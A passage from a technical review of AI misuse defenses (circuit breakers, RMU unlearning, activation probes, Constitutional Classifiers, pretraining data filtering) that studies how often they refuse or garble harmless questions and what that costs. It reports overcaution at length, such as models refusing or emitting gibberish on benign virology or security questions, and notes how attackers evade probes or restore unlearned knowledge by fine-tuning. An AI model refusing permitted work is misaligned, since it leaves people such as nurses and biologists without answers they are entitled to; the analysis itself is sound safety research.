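The jump from the middle figures to the last ones is much clearer. Lu and colleagues collected the extra harmful replies through conversations that approach a harmful subject indirectly. Such replies may look more like ordinary informative answers than direct replies to blunt requests do, and training RR on them could make it reroute more ordinary answers. Whatever the reason, changing the forget set while keeping the same method more than doubled Llama-3's refusals on OR-Bench.

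General ability hardly changed. With the multi-turn material included, Llama-3's MMLU score fell from 68.3% to 67.7%, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 79.1% to 78.5%. The same model refused 52% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, which a developer who looked only at the standard ability tests would have missed.

RR with the multi-turn material also sharply increased refusals on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 1.3% to 32.0% on OR-Bench and from 4.0% to 64.3% on PHTest. The increases were much smaller on two models trained to reason at length before answering. On one of these, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, refusals of OR-Bench prompts rose only from 1.0% to 3.7%. But RR barely reduced that model's compliance with harmful requests either, so the defense probably seldom fired.

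The highest rates come from the hard OR-Bench prompts. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) measured the Benign Garble Rate, the share of answers to harmless prompts that come out as gibberish. With circuit breakers, the rate over 1,320 prompts was 77% on Llama-3 and 22.1% on Mistral.

Those rates come from prompts that Cui and colleagues chose because they are difficult for models, so they don't show how often rerouting fires in everyday use. For comparison, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of the hard set. A separate classifier blocked 17.4%, and the model refused another 6.2%. Wertheizer and colleagues were also promoting a rival defense, which is another reason for caution. Even so, 77% is too high to dismiss, and it counts only garbled answers, not coherent refusals.

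Llama-3 produced gibberish much more often than Mistral, but in Lu and colleagues' tests Mistral refused more often than Llama-3 on OR-Bench. This reversal could come from differences in training or scoring, or from one model tending to produce gibberish where the other refuses. It is hard to say which base model tolerates RR better until someone counts refusals and gibberish separately on the same RR models and prompts.

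### Longer conversations

All of these tests on harmless prompts use single requests. Lu and colleagues used multi-turn material only for training and for testing attacks, and Zou and colleagues describe their work as focused on single-turn conversations. There seems to be no published false-alarm rate for RR over whole harmless conversations, which is a serious gap because people usually send a chatbot more than one message.

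Even a low failure rate per message can affect many conversations. If each message had an independent 4% chance of causing an extra failure, about a third of ten-message conversations would contain at least one. Real failures are unlikely to be independent. They would probably cluster in conversations about crime, medicine or security, so they would affect fewer users, but would affect those users repeatedly.

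Earlier turns in a conversation could make rerouting more or less likely. An alarming word early on remains part of the input for every later answer, so it might keep triggering the defense. But *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* found that when an RR model processed a reply with the earlier turns included, its activations moved closer to those for ordinary chat. The experiment used attacks, but if harmless conversations have the same effect, RR might not block a borderline question that it would block in isolation. Replaying multi-turn WildChat conversations through the original and RR versions of Llama-3, and comparing activations at each turn, would show which effect is larger.

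### What the user sees

A false alarm can look like an ordinary refusal. The person who mentioned the drug-dealing neighbor got a reply that the model could not give guidance on illegal or harmful activities. The refusal was wrong, but it gave a reason, so the user could explain that they were worried about their safety or ask again without mentioning explosives.

A user who gets gibberish can't tell whether the question set off a safety measure, the service has a fault, or the model can't handle the subject. Someone who suspects a fault will probably resend the question, which may well fail again. The Covid patient could have dropped "without breaking the law" if the model had objected to the phrase, but a page of broken words would not have shown that the phrase was the problem.

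An answer can also break down partway through. Zou and colleagues report that an RR model under attack commonly begins to answer, then switches to meaningless text before revealing anything harmful. A harmless answer could fail the same way if it reached a sensitive word in its third paragraph. If the service cut off the meaningless text, the user would see an answer that stops without explanation. The studies of harmless prompts don't report how often answers break down this way.

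Developers also have trouble with unexplained failures. A separate classifier that blocks a request leaves a record developers can count and review. RR changes the model's own calculations and leaves no such record unless the developer adds a way to detect it. Developers may first learn of a problem from complaints, and users who think the model is just bad at their subject may not complain.

As a partial remedy, Zou and colleagues suggested using a small classifier to detect from the activations when RR has fired, stop the answer and tell the user that the system considers the request harmful. Lu and colleagues similarly used hand-written rules to spot gibberish from a reasoning model and replace it with a refusal. For a harmless request, the message would be false and perhaps insulting, but the user would at least know to rephrase the question or appeal.

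## What does catching more misuse cost in false alarms?

RR raised Llama-3's refusals of ordinary requests by about 4 percentage points. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how much misuse RR stops and how rare misuse is among the requests a model receives. A defense that triggers more readily usually stops more attacks but also more harmless questions. With RMU and RR, developers have to choose the balance between the two during training.

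### Setting the balance

A separate classifier gives each request a score for how harmful it looks and blocks requests that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false-positive rate together. Precision usually falls, because the newly blocked requests look less harmful than the ones above the old threshold. The earlier invented example had 50 harmful and 950 benign questions. With a movable threshold, it might look like this:

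| Threshold | Harmful questions blocked | Benign questions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 38 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 48 | 150 | 24% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 stops three more harmful questions and 112 more benign ones. A developer who dislikes that tradeoff can raise the threshold again without retraining.

RMU and RR have no threshold, so each trained model gives the developer only one row of such a table. To get another row, the developer has to retrain with different settings or texts. For RMU, one such setting is the retain weight $\alpha$. In RR, $\alpha$ multiplies both losses, so changing it doesn't change their ratio. The balance in RR depends on the schedule that shifts weight from one loss to the other, and on the layers, steps and texts.

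Zou and colleagues chose RR's settings using attacks from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. In their experiments with the training texts, leaving the refusal examples out of Llama-3's retain set cut average attack success from 2.5% to 0.6% but lowered the model's conversation score. They did not report how often the variants in these experiments refused harmless requests, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

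Li and colleagues searched more widely. For RMU on Zephyr, they tried every layer from the third to the last, with 150, 300 or 500 training steps, and also tuned $\alpha$. They tried 36 combinations each for LLMU and SSD, and at least 18 for SCRUB. They then plotted the resulting models by WMDP and MMLU accuracy. The best models form a frontier, where no other setting gives both a lower WMDP score and a higher MMLU score. RMU did better than the other methods, although the plot used the early version that steered toward a novice's knowledge.

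The ranking depends on what one counts as the cost. This table uses the final Zephyr models and divides the points each method removed from WMDP biology by the points it lost elsewhere:

| Method | WMDP biology removed | Removed per point of MMLU lost | Removed per point of virology lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 4.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| SSD | 13.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| SCRUB | 19.9 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| RMU | 32.5 | 32.5 | 1.2 |

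RMU is about eleven times as efficient as SCRUB when damage is measured on MMLU as a whole, but no more efficient when it is measured on virology, where SCRUB's small lead could be chance. RMU still removes far more hazardous biology knowledge than SCRUB. But a developer who picked settings from the published frontier would minimize damage to overall MMLU, not to virology. A frontier with virology on one axis would be more useful to anyone serving biologists.

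### RR against a probe with the same false-alarm rate

A comparison at matched refusal rates tests whether RR's robustness comes only from refusing more. Zou and colleagues compared RR with their activation classifiers, which they call harmfulness probes, at about the same refusal rate on WildChat. One probe was linear, meaning that it scored a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The other was an MLP, a small neural network with two hidden layers:

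| | Llama-3: WildChat refusals | Llama-3: attack success | Mistral: WildChat refusals | Mistral: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.2% | 32.6% | 2.0% | 80.6% |
| Linear probe | 6.2% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 19.0% |
| MLP probe | 6.2% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| RR | 6.2% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 11.2% |

Attack success is an average over harmful requests sent plainly and with four kinds of attack. On Llama-3, RR let through fewer than half as many harmful requests as the better probe, so refusing more WildChat requests isn't the only reason for its advantage there. On Mistral, the gap is smaller and less consistent. The MLP probe did better than RR on hand-written jailbreaks (5.2% succeeded, versus 6.8% for RR) and on an attack that adjusts the model's input vectors directly (13.0% versus 15.7%). RR's largest proportional advantage on Mistral was on plain requests, where 4.9% succeeded,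 versus 12.5% for the probe.

The test probably flatters the probes, because attackers who knew about them could have searched for wording that kept their scores low.

But the match holds only for WildChat. RR's false alarms are much more common on OR-Bench, where Confirm Labs measured a 38.5% refusal rate. If a probe with the same WildChat rate refused only 15% of OR-Bench prompts, a developer could lower its threshold until it also refused 38.5% of them, which would stop more attacks. The comparison would then look less favorable to RR. Zou and colleagues' results don't show whether that would happen.

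### Rare misuse and precision

Even a defense with high recall can be wrong nearly every time it fires. Let $\pi$ be the base rate (the share of conversations that are harmful), $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. Out of $N$ conversations, $\pi N$ are harmful, and the defense fires on $r\pi N$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ are benign, and it fires on $f(1-\pi)N$ of those. This gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

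Take one million conversations, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 4%, which is about what RR added on WildChat. The result depends heavily on how many of the conversations are harmful:

| | 100 harmful (0.01%) | 10,000 harmful (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct firings | 90 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 39,996 | 39,600 |
| Precision | 0.2% | 18.5% |

In the first case, about one firing in 445 (0.22%) is correct. Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise precision only to 0.25%, while halving the false-positive rate would roughly double precision from its current level. For half the firings to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or 90 false alarms per million conversations.

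The base rate depends on what the developer counts as harmful. RR's forget set includes drugs and other common crimes, so a base rate near 1% is more plausible for RR than for RMU, which targets knowledge for biological weapons and cyberattacks. If RMU's base rate is lower, the same false-positive rate would make its precision much worse.

### An average can hide the people affected

The formula treats all benign conversations alike, but the false alarms from these defenses cluster around certain subjects. Suppose virologists hold 1,000 of the million conversations, and the defense fires on 45% of theirs and 0.01% of everyone else's. The 45% is close to the share of harmless adjacent questions that Ko and colleagues' RMU model failed completely. The defense would then raise about 550 false alarms, an overall rate of 0.055%. That rate would probably please a developer, but virologists would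 lose nearly half their conversations and account for 82% of all the false alarms.

Real classifiers show the same pattern in a milder form. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested them on ordinary coding requests and on what they call hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. One asks how attackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. They also had a model rewrite attacks as stories, to see how many the classifiers would miss. These are four of the sixteen classifiers they compared:

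| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe found by automated search | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 27.6% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 20.7% |
| Probe that missed the fewest rewritten attacks | 1.9% | 17.5% | 70.5% | 3.9% |

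Every classifier in the table flagged harmless security questions at least nine times as often as ordinary coding requests. The probe in the last row missed only 3.9% of the rewritten attacks, but it flagged 70.5% of the harmless security conversations and, in another test, 44% of very long coding prompts. The percentages are consistent with samples of about 149 security questions and 61 security conversations, so gaps of a few points between classifiers could be chance.

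### Rates on live traffic

Anthropic has published the clearest figures for a safeguard on live traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 additional refusals.

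Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four later systems. They also paid people to attack them, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| System | Live queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
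| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The second system had roughly half the refusals and half the vulnerability rate of the first. A better detector can therefore reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, whereas moving an existing detector's threshold reduces one and increases the other. The last three systems are hard to rank by robustness because they differ by only a few vulnerabilities.

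The 0.05% figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, beginning in December 2025. It is the share of all queries that were flagged, correctly or not. At that rate, the system would flag 500 queries in a million. If 90 of those flags were correct, precision would be 18%, and the other 410 would be false alarms. The earlier example had the same number of correct flags but about 40,000 false alarms.

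The comparison with RR isn't fair, because RR covers many more kinds of harm. RR also disrupts the answer directly when it fires, with no second check. In the last system, the probe alone flagged about 5.5% of traffic, more than the 4 percentage points that RR added on WildChat, but a flag only sent the conversation to a second classifier, which cleared nearly all of the flagged conversations.

The overall rate doesn't measure how often these systems flag biologists' harmless questions. Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat requests, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. Matching two defenses on ordinary chat, as Zou and colleagues did with RR and their probes, therefore doesn't ensure that they flag harmless scientific requests equally often.

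Google has also deployed probes informed by Kramár and colleagues' work, but the error rates in the table above come from test sets, not live traffic.

### Low rates on familiar prompts

A test can also show no false alarms because it is small or too similar to the training data. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) combined a detector with steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. If the detector flagged a prompt as harmful, the system steered the model toward refusal for the whole answer.

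With the detector, the model Falcon-Mamba-7B refused 12% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, the same share as without any defense. Steering on every prompt raised that share to 86%. Attacks succeeded equally often under both defenses, so the detector greatly reduced false alarms without weakening the defense against those attacks.

The detector fired on none of the 100 harmless prompts, but a detector with a true false-positive rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no alarms in 100 prompts. At that rate, a service with a million benign conversations would have 30,000 false alarms. To rule out a rate above 0.05% with 95% confidence, researchers would need about 6,000 prompts without an alarm.

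The prompts were also the same kind as the detector's training data, and Bosco and Srinivasan acknowledge that this makes the test weak. The detector fired on 21% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard set.

Unfamiliar kinds of harm cause a similar drop in performance. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studied safety routers, which send each request to whichever of several models seems least likely to answer harmfully. It evaluated their risk predictions by AUROC, the probability that a request that led to a harmful answer gets a higher risk score than one that didn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. AUROC was 0.856 when the test requests came from the same categories of harm as the training requests, but 0.651 when the categories were new. A threshold chosen on familiar categories could therefore miss more attacks, raise more false alarms, or both when requests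 come from new categories.

Choosing a model only for how little harm it produces can mean choosing one that refuses harmless requests more often. In Bhatti and Vaddina's comparison of 44 models, the least harmful one refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate.

### When is firing worth the cost?

Low precision doesn't by itself make a defense a bad idea, since one prevented attack may be worth many spoiled answers. Let $C_m$ be the harm that firing prevents when a question is harmful, and $C_f$ the cost of firing on a benign question. If a question has probability $p$ of being harmful, firing is worthwhile when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

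$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If preventing one misuse is worth 1,000 false alarms, the defense should fire on any question with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. For a whole defense, the condition becomes

$$\frac{C_m}{C_f} > \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi r}.$$

The right side is the number of false alarms per correct firing. In the million-conversation example, it is 444 when 100 conversations are harmful and 4.4 when 10,000 are. A developer who would accept at most 100 false alarms to prevent one misuse should reject the defense in the first case and use it in the second.

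For a catastrophic weapon, $C_m$ could be enormous, but it is smaller than the full harm of an attack because many people who ask harmful questions would never carry one out, and some would find the answer elsewhere. Others would keep trying. If a defense had a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

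A defense can also pass this test and still fire too often. Suppose preventing one misuse is worth 20 false alarms. In the table of invented thresholds, the developer should then stay at 0.5, because lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds about 37 false alarms for each extra harmful question stopped, even though the overall ratio at 0.3 is only about three false alarms per correct firing. With RMU or RR, this comparison requires training and testing several models.

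Kramár and colleagues published a rule of this kind for their classifiers. Their combined error score weights the false-positive rate on ordinary requests by 50, the rate of missed attacks by 5, and the false-positive rate on harmless security questions by 2. Because these weights apply to rates, they reflect how common each kind of request is as well as how bad each error is. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, the weights of 5 and 50 would imply that missing an attack is about as bad as 1,000 false alarms on ordinary requests.

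The weight of 2 could mean that security questions are rare, that the developers mind false alarms on them less, or both. They write that occasionally flagging such questions is acceptable. These questions had even less influence than the weight suggests, because the data used to choose the threshold contained none of them. They counted only in training and in the final score.

With a single threshold for all users, false alarms also harm some people much more than others. A student who doesn't get an answer about viruses can open a textbook, but a nurse on a poisons hotline may need the answer at once. Raising the threshold for everyone would help the nurse but let more attacks through, which is one reason to consider separate access for vetted users.

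## Can the trigger be made more selective?

A more selective trigger could ease the tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks. Researchers have tried to build one by changing the training texts and by corrupting the model's activations more narrowly. Others avoid the need for a trigger by keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model during its original training.

Weakening a defense also reduces false alarms, so a reported improvement means little unless protection stayed about the same. The improvement also has to appear on harmless questions near the dangerous topic, not only in the average MMLU score. Few repairs meet both conditions, though Dang and colleagues' random noise came close for college biology on Llama-3.

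### Retain texts closer to the target

RMU's retain set contained almost no text near the boundary between harmless and dangerous topics, so the obvious fix is to include harmless biology and computing texts. Li and colleagues had left such texts out because RMU worked better without them, but they released their two unused sets and encouraged others to develop methods that could benefit from them.

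Chen and colleagues later measured how badly RMU copes with related text. They ran it on Zephyr with WikiText as the retain set, then with texts from the same field as the forget set. In biology, the forget and retain sets had a 21% overlap in individual words, and in cybersecurity 28%. The table includes SRMU, their own method:

| Zephyr-7B | Retain set | All MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
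|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 58.5 | 64.7 | 44.8 |
| RMU | WikiText | 56.9 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| Adaptive RMU | WikiText | 55.0 | 25.3 | 26.7 |
| SRMU | WikiText | 57.1 | 28.5 | 25.8 |
| RMU | Same field | 51.9 | 48.5 | 41.1 |
| Adaptive RMU | Same field | 51.2 | 49.3 | 37.7 |
| SRMU | Same field | 52.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |

Zephyr kept about 10% of its above-chance accuracy on hazardous biology after RMU with WikiText, and 59% after RMU with related text. Average MMLU also fell further with related text, by 6.6 points instead of 1.6, probably because that text didn't help preserve accuracy in law, history and other distant subjects. Chen and colleagues replaced WikiText rather than adding to it, so a mixture might avoid the larger MMLU drop.

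These scores don't show whether the model kept its knowledge of virology or computer security, which was the reason for trying related text. Li and colleagues' retain sets might not have helped much with either subject, since they probably contained little text about them. A retain set made from introductory virology and security textbooks would address the losses more directly.

RR's retain set already includes texts near the boundary, such as refusal examples and the XSTest prompts. The refusal examples help Llama-3 keep its general ability but slightly raise the attack success rate. When Zou and colleagues expanded the set of harmful texts with harmful replies that omitted the original requests, average attack success fell from 5.8% to 2.5% and the conversation score hardly changed.

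Zou and colleagues did not test a version without XSTest, so its contribution is unknown. XSTest evidently didn't make the model tolerate alarming words in general, since the RR version of Llama-3 refused many OR-Bench prompts.

### Retraining on the questions that broke

A developer could also find the harmless questions that an unlearned model fails and train the model on them. Ko and colleagues tried this on LLMU, not on RMU, and scored each repaired model on its 50 forget samples and 161 adjacent questions.

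They first fine-tuned the unlearned model only on the adjacent questions and on the knowledge holes that their search had found. One version used ordinary training on answers (gradient descent). The other penalized differences between two models' output probabilities (KL divergence), presumably those of the repaired model and the original. They then searched each repaired model for new holes:

| LLMU model | Harmful answers | Adjacent questions rated 1 | Holes used in the repair rated 1 | Holes from a fresh search rated 1 |
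|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 0% | 38.5% | | 89.4% |
| Gradient descent | 10% | 0% | 10.6% | 65.5% |
| KL divergence | 90% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% |

The KL version of the repair practically undid the unlearning, bringing back harmful answers for about 45 of the 50 samples, compared with about five for gradient descent. The return of harmful answers is unsurprising because the repair included no forget loss to maintain the unlearning. Both versions fixed every adjacent question, but the models had just trained on those questions, so the result is little evidence of how they would handle others.

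In their other repair, Ko and colleagues kept the forget loss and added 600 holes, 100 adjacent questions and 117 ordinary questions to the retain set. They repeated the unlearning until harmful answers stopped, searched for new holes, and started again. The share of adjacent questions with the lowest rating was 38.5% at the start, then 8.1%, 65.2% and 27.6% after the three successive rounds.

The first round greatly improved results on benign neighbors with no measured loss of protection, which is rare. Only 13 of the 161 questions still failed. Even if all 13 were among the 61 questions left out of the retain set, only 21% of those 61 would have failed, so the benefit probably extended beyond the questions used in training. But 105 questions failed after the second round, and at least 44 of them must have been in the retain set. Results varied so much between rounds that the first round's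 success may have been luck.

Each new search found more failures, and the model failed between 87% and 95% of the questions the search produced. Ko and colleagues call this an onion effect, in which fixing one layer of failures exposes another. However, because the search selects for failures, the rate would be high even if the total number of failures had fallen. Testing the model on a fixed sample of harmless questions, never used in any repair, would show whether the total had fallen.

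### Aiming the corruption at particular features

SRMU (Selective Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) keeps RMU's two losses but changes the target. RMU picks its direction at random, without regard to which numbers in an activation matter most for hazardous text. Chen and colleagues first run both training sets through the model and average the activations at the chosen layer, which gives $v_f$ for the forget set and $v_r$ for the retain set. In the version that worked best, they score each number $i$ in the activation by

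$$I_i = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{v_{f,i}}{v_{r,i} + \epsilon}\right),$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. They divide the scores by the largest one, so that the top score is 1. (The formula only makes sense for positive averages, so they presumably use absolute values.) The new target is

$$T = c\,\mathbf{V} \odot I,$$

where $\mathbf{V}$ is a random list of +1s and −1s and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

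Suppose an activation has two numbers, which average (6, 2) on the forget set and (1, 4) on the retain set. Their raw scores are 1.95 and 0.41, which become 1 and 0.21 when divided by the larger score. If $\mathbf{V}$ is (−1, 1) and $c$ is 20, the target is (−20, 4.2). Training pushes hardest on the first number, which is much larger in hazardous text.

When SRMU fires, it overwrites the whole activation, including the numbers with low scores. A score of 0 would make the target 0, whatever the original value. The scores affect how the activation is corrupted, but the two training sets still determine which questions trigger the corruption. Any benefit to nearby harmless questions must therefore be indirect, perhaps because the model can reach the new target by changing features that harmless text rarely uses.

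SRMU has only small advantages over RMU when WikiText is the retain set. The advantages are clearer with related text, where SRMU lowered the hazardous biology score by 26 points, compared with 16 for RMU, and its MMLU score fell slightly less. But RMU with WikiText did better than SRMU with related text in every column of the table above. SRMU with related text would be worth choosing only if it preserved the model's knowledge of virology or computer security.

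The SRMU paper also tests the method's parts separately, using WikiText. Removing the scores lowered average MMLU from 57.1 to 51.7, but WMDP accuracy only from 27.2 to 25.0. This seems to strongly support aiming at particular features, though some of the scores' benefit may come from gentler corruption. Removing them also makes the target vector longer, because every entry then has the full size $c$.

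Another option is to leave the trigger as it is and make a misfire less damaging. *Beyond Forgetting* adds a meaningful direction, such as one for refusal, to each hazardous activation. With the refusal direction, a harmless question that sets off the defense might get a clear refusal instead of broken text. With the truthfulness direction, Zephyr scored 54.9 on MMLU and 28.2 on WMDP, slightly worse on both than with a random direction (55.9 and 25.6). This approach changes what users see after a false alarm, but there is no reason to expect it to make false alarms rarer.

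### Removing what different facts have in common

A more radical approach changes the training step itself. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, begin by asking why forgetting one fact damages another. When they trained a small Llama model to forget that Paris is the capital of France, the same update weakened its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much. It weakened more distant facts only about 8% as much.

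The reason lies in how training changes weights. For one token, the update to a weight matrix is the product of the activation $\mathbf{a}$ that enters it and the gradient $\mathbf{g}$, which measures how the loss responds to the matrix's output. With learning rate $\eta$, the output for some other activation $\mathbf{b}$ then changes by

$$-\eta\,\mathbf{g}\,(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}).$$

The damage to another fact is therefore proportional to the overlap $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}$ between the two activations, and much of any activation consists of general features that many facts share.

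Suppose the hazardous fact to forget has the activation (3, −4) and a harmless neighbor has (3, 0). The hazardous fact's overlap with the neighbor is 9, and its overlap with itself is 25. If the first number represents a feature common to most texts, setting it to zero before computing the update leaves (0, −4). The overlap is now 0 with the neighbor and 16 with the hazardous fact, so the update keeps 64% of its strength on the hazardous fact and doesn't affect the neighbor.

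CIR does this with directions instead of single numbers. Sondej and Yang run the forget texts through the model and record the activations entering each MLP block and the gradients at its output. They compute the average activation and the 24 directions along which the activations vary most (the principal components), then do the same for the gradients with 36 directions. They subtract these shared parts, update the weights from what remains, and recompute the directions after each pass through the texts. Because the directions come from the forget texts, a feature such as "this is about a virus" should be among those removed before the update, which in principle would protect introductory virology.

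Sondej and Yang also changed RR's loss to minimize the dot product between the new and original outputs of each MLP block, rather than the cosine similarity between new and original activations. A model can lower cosine similarity by adding a large random vector to the activation, which may be why activation norms grow so much when RR fires. Adding such a vector doesn't reduce the dot product in the same way.

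Their forget set avoids much of the harmless text in the research papers RMU trains on. They chose 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP and had a language model write three concise sentences stating each fact. Leaving out the extra text greatly reduced the damage to other knowledge.

Sondej and Yang measured protection by letting an attacker fine-tune the unlearned Llama-3.1-8B on some of the facts, then testing it on others. They stopped CIR once the model's loss on WikiText had risen by 0.1%. At that limit, RR and another baseline each lowered WMDP accuracy by at most one point, so Sondej and Yang allowed the baselines a 3% rise. Even so, CIR's reduction in accuracy, measured after the attack, was 80 times that of the best baseline in biology and 30 times in cybersecurity. The biology ratio is so large because the baseline's reduction was close to zero.

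A comparison from their search for settings is easier to interpret because every method had the same 0.5% WikiText limit and none used retain training. The lowest cybersecurity accuracy after the attack was 55.2% with RR's loss, 43.7% with RR's loss plus CIR, and 37.4% with CIR and the new loss. Subtracting the shared features therefore gave considerably more protection under the same limit on measured damage.

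But WikiText loss is a poor measure of damage to neighboring topics. If one token in a thousand concerned viruses, the loss on those tokens could double while the total rose by only about 0.1%. Sondej and Yang used general biology and computing texts as retain sets, which may have helped, but they did not test the model on virology or computer security questions.

CIR also had an easier task than RMU, because it trained on the facts in the test and did not have to generalize from research papers. A method that removes only listed facts should rarely damage harmless related knowledge, but it may leave dangerous facts that aren't on the list. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that real protection would require orders of magnitude more facts. Experts would have to write the texts, and publishing them would be dangerous.

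Developers may not have to accept false alarms in exchange for protection. In 50 unlearning runs, the forgetting that happened before general loss rose by 0.1% survived the attack, while the attack usually reversed later forgetting. The researchers suggest that heavy-handed unlearning breaks features that hazardous and harmless facts share, and that an attacker can repair those features by training on related text. If so, damaging nearby harmless knowledge adds little lasting protection against someone who can fine-tune the model, though it may still help when attackers can only send prompts.

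### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

A developer who trains a model from scratch can remove hazardous texts before the model learns from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for several models with 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model extract key terms from WMDP's biology forget set, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strong filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set and 9% of a smaller set used at the end of training. Their weak filter sent flagged documents in the smaller set to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them.

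Filtering has false positives too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier has a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%, so more than half the documents it flags are harmless. These mistakes do less harm than a false trigger in a finished model, because the model can still learn a discarded fact from another document. Together they could still remove a lot of harmless virology material, because many introductory texts would contain two of the blocked terms.

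O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with an unfiltered model that used circuit breaking. Protection was roughly equal when nobody tampered with the models. Circuit breaking suppressed hazardous biology slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They describe both methods' effects on general ability as similarly minor.

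The benign neighbors were MMLU's high school and college biology questions. Virology was left out because it overlaps too much with WMDP. Treating virology as hazardous is defensible, but leaving it out excludes the subject RMU damaged most. RMU also largely spared college biology, so a good score there doesn't show that filtering is more selective than RMU.

The clearest difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer. They wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, but the models with circuit breaking often still failed. This is a weakness of filtering as a defense, because an attacker can supply the missing text, but it would help a student. A filtered model that had never learned about viral capsids could still explain a textbook page about them, while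 a model with an overactive trigger might produce nonsense. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model removes this weakness, but it also brings back a trigger that can fire on harmless questions.

Shilov and colleagues try to avoid discarding documents at all. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of the model for the knowledge to be removed: one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each block. During training, they treat three groups of text differently:

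| Text | What training does |
|---|---|
| Labeled as hazardous | Updates only the reserved parameters |
| Labeled as harmless | Switches the reserved parameters off and updates the rest |
| Unlabeled | Updates everything as usual |

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. In their main experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using all biology articles as a stand-in for hazardous text. They compared it with a model trained without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science (strict filtering).

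Unlike most of the work on RMU, this experiment plots forgetting against damage to neighboring subjects. At any given loss on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model, so it forgot more biology for the same damage. By the end of training, its loss on the neighboring subjects was between those of the two filtered models, and its loss on biology was higher than both. SGTM needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

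Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with RMU only on how fast an attacker could restore the biology knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that SGTM is more selective. RMU's protection was gone after 13 million tokens of biology text, and SGTM's after 92 million. They also measured how well the models predict text instead of using WMDP, because models this small can't give meaningful results on it. And since the target was all of biology, the neighboring topics were other whole sciences, not introductory questions within the same field.

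SGTM works despite missing labels because the reserved parameters tend to absorb unlabeled text on the same subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the rest of the model learned about as much from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from 1 million.

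That absorption could also remove harmless knowledge close to the dangerous topic. If developers labeled only expert virology as hazardous, some of the introductory virology in the unlabeled text might also settle in the reserved parameters and be deleted with them. The Wikipedia results are consistent with this, since SGTM predicted text on medicine, chemistry and environmental science less well than the weakly filtered model did, although its general inefficiency may explain some of the gap. Developers could counter this by labeling introductory virology as harmless, which would force the rest of the model to learn it, but they would then have to decide which documents count as introductory.

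## How can legitimate experts get the blocked answers?

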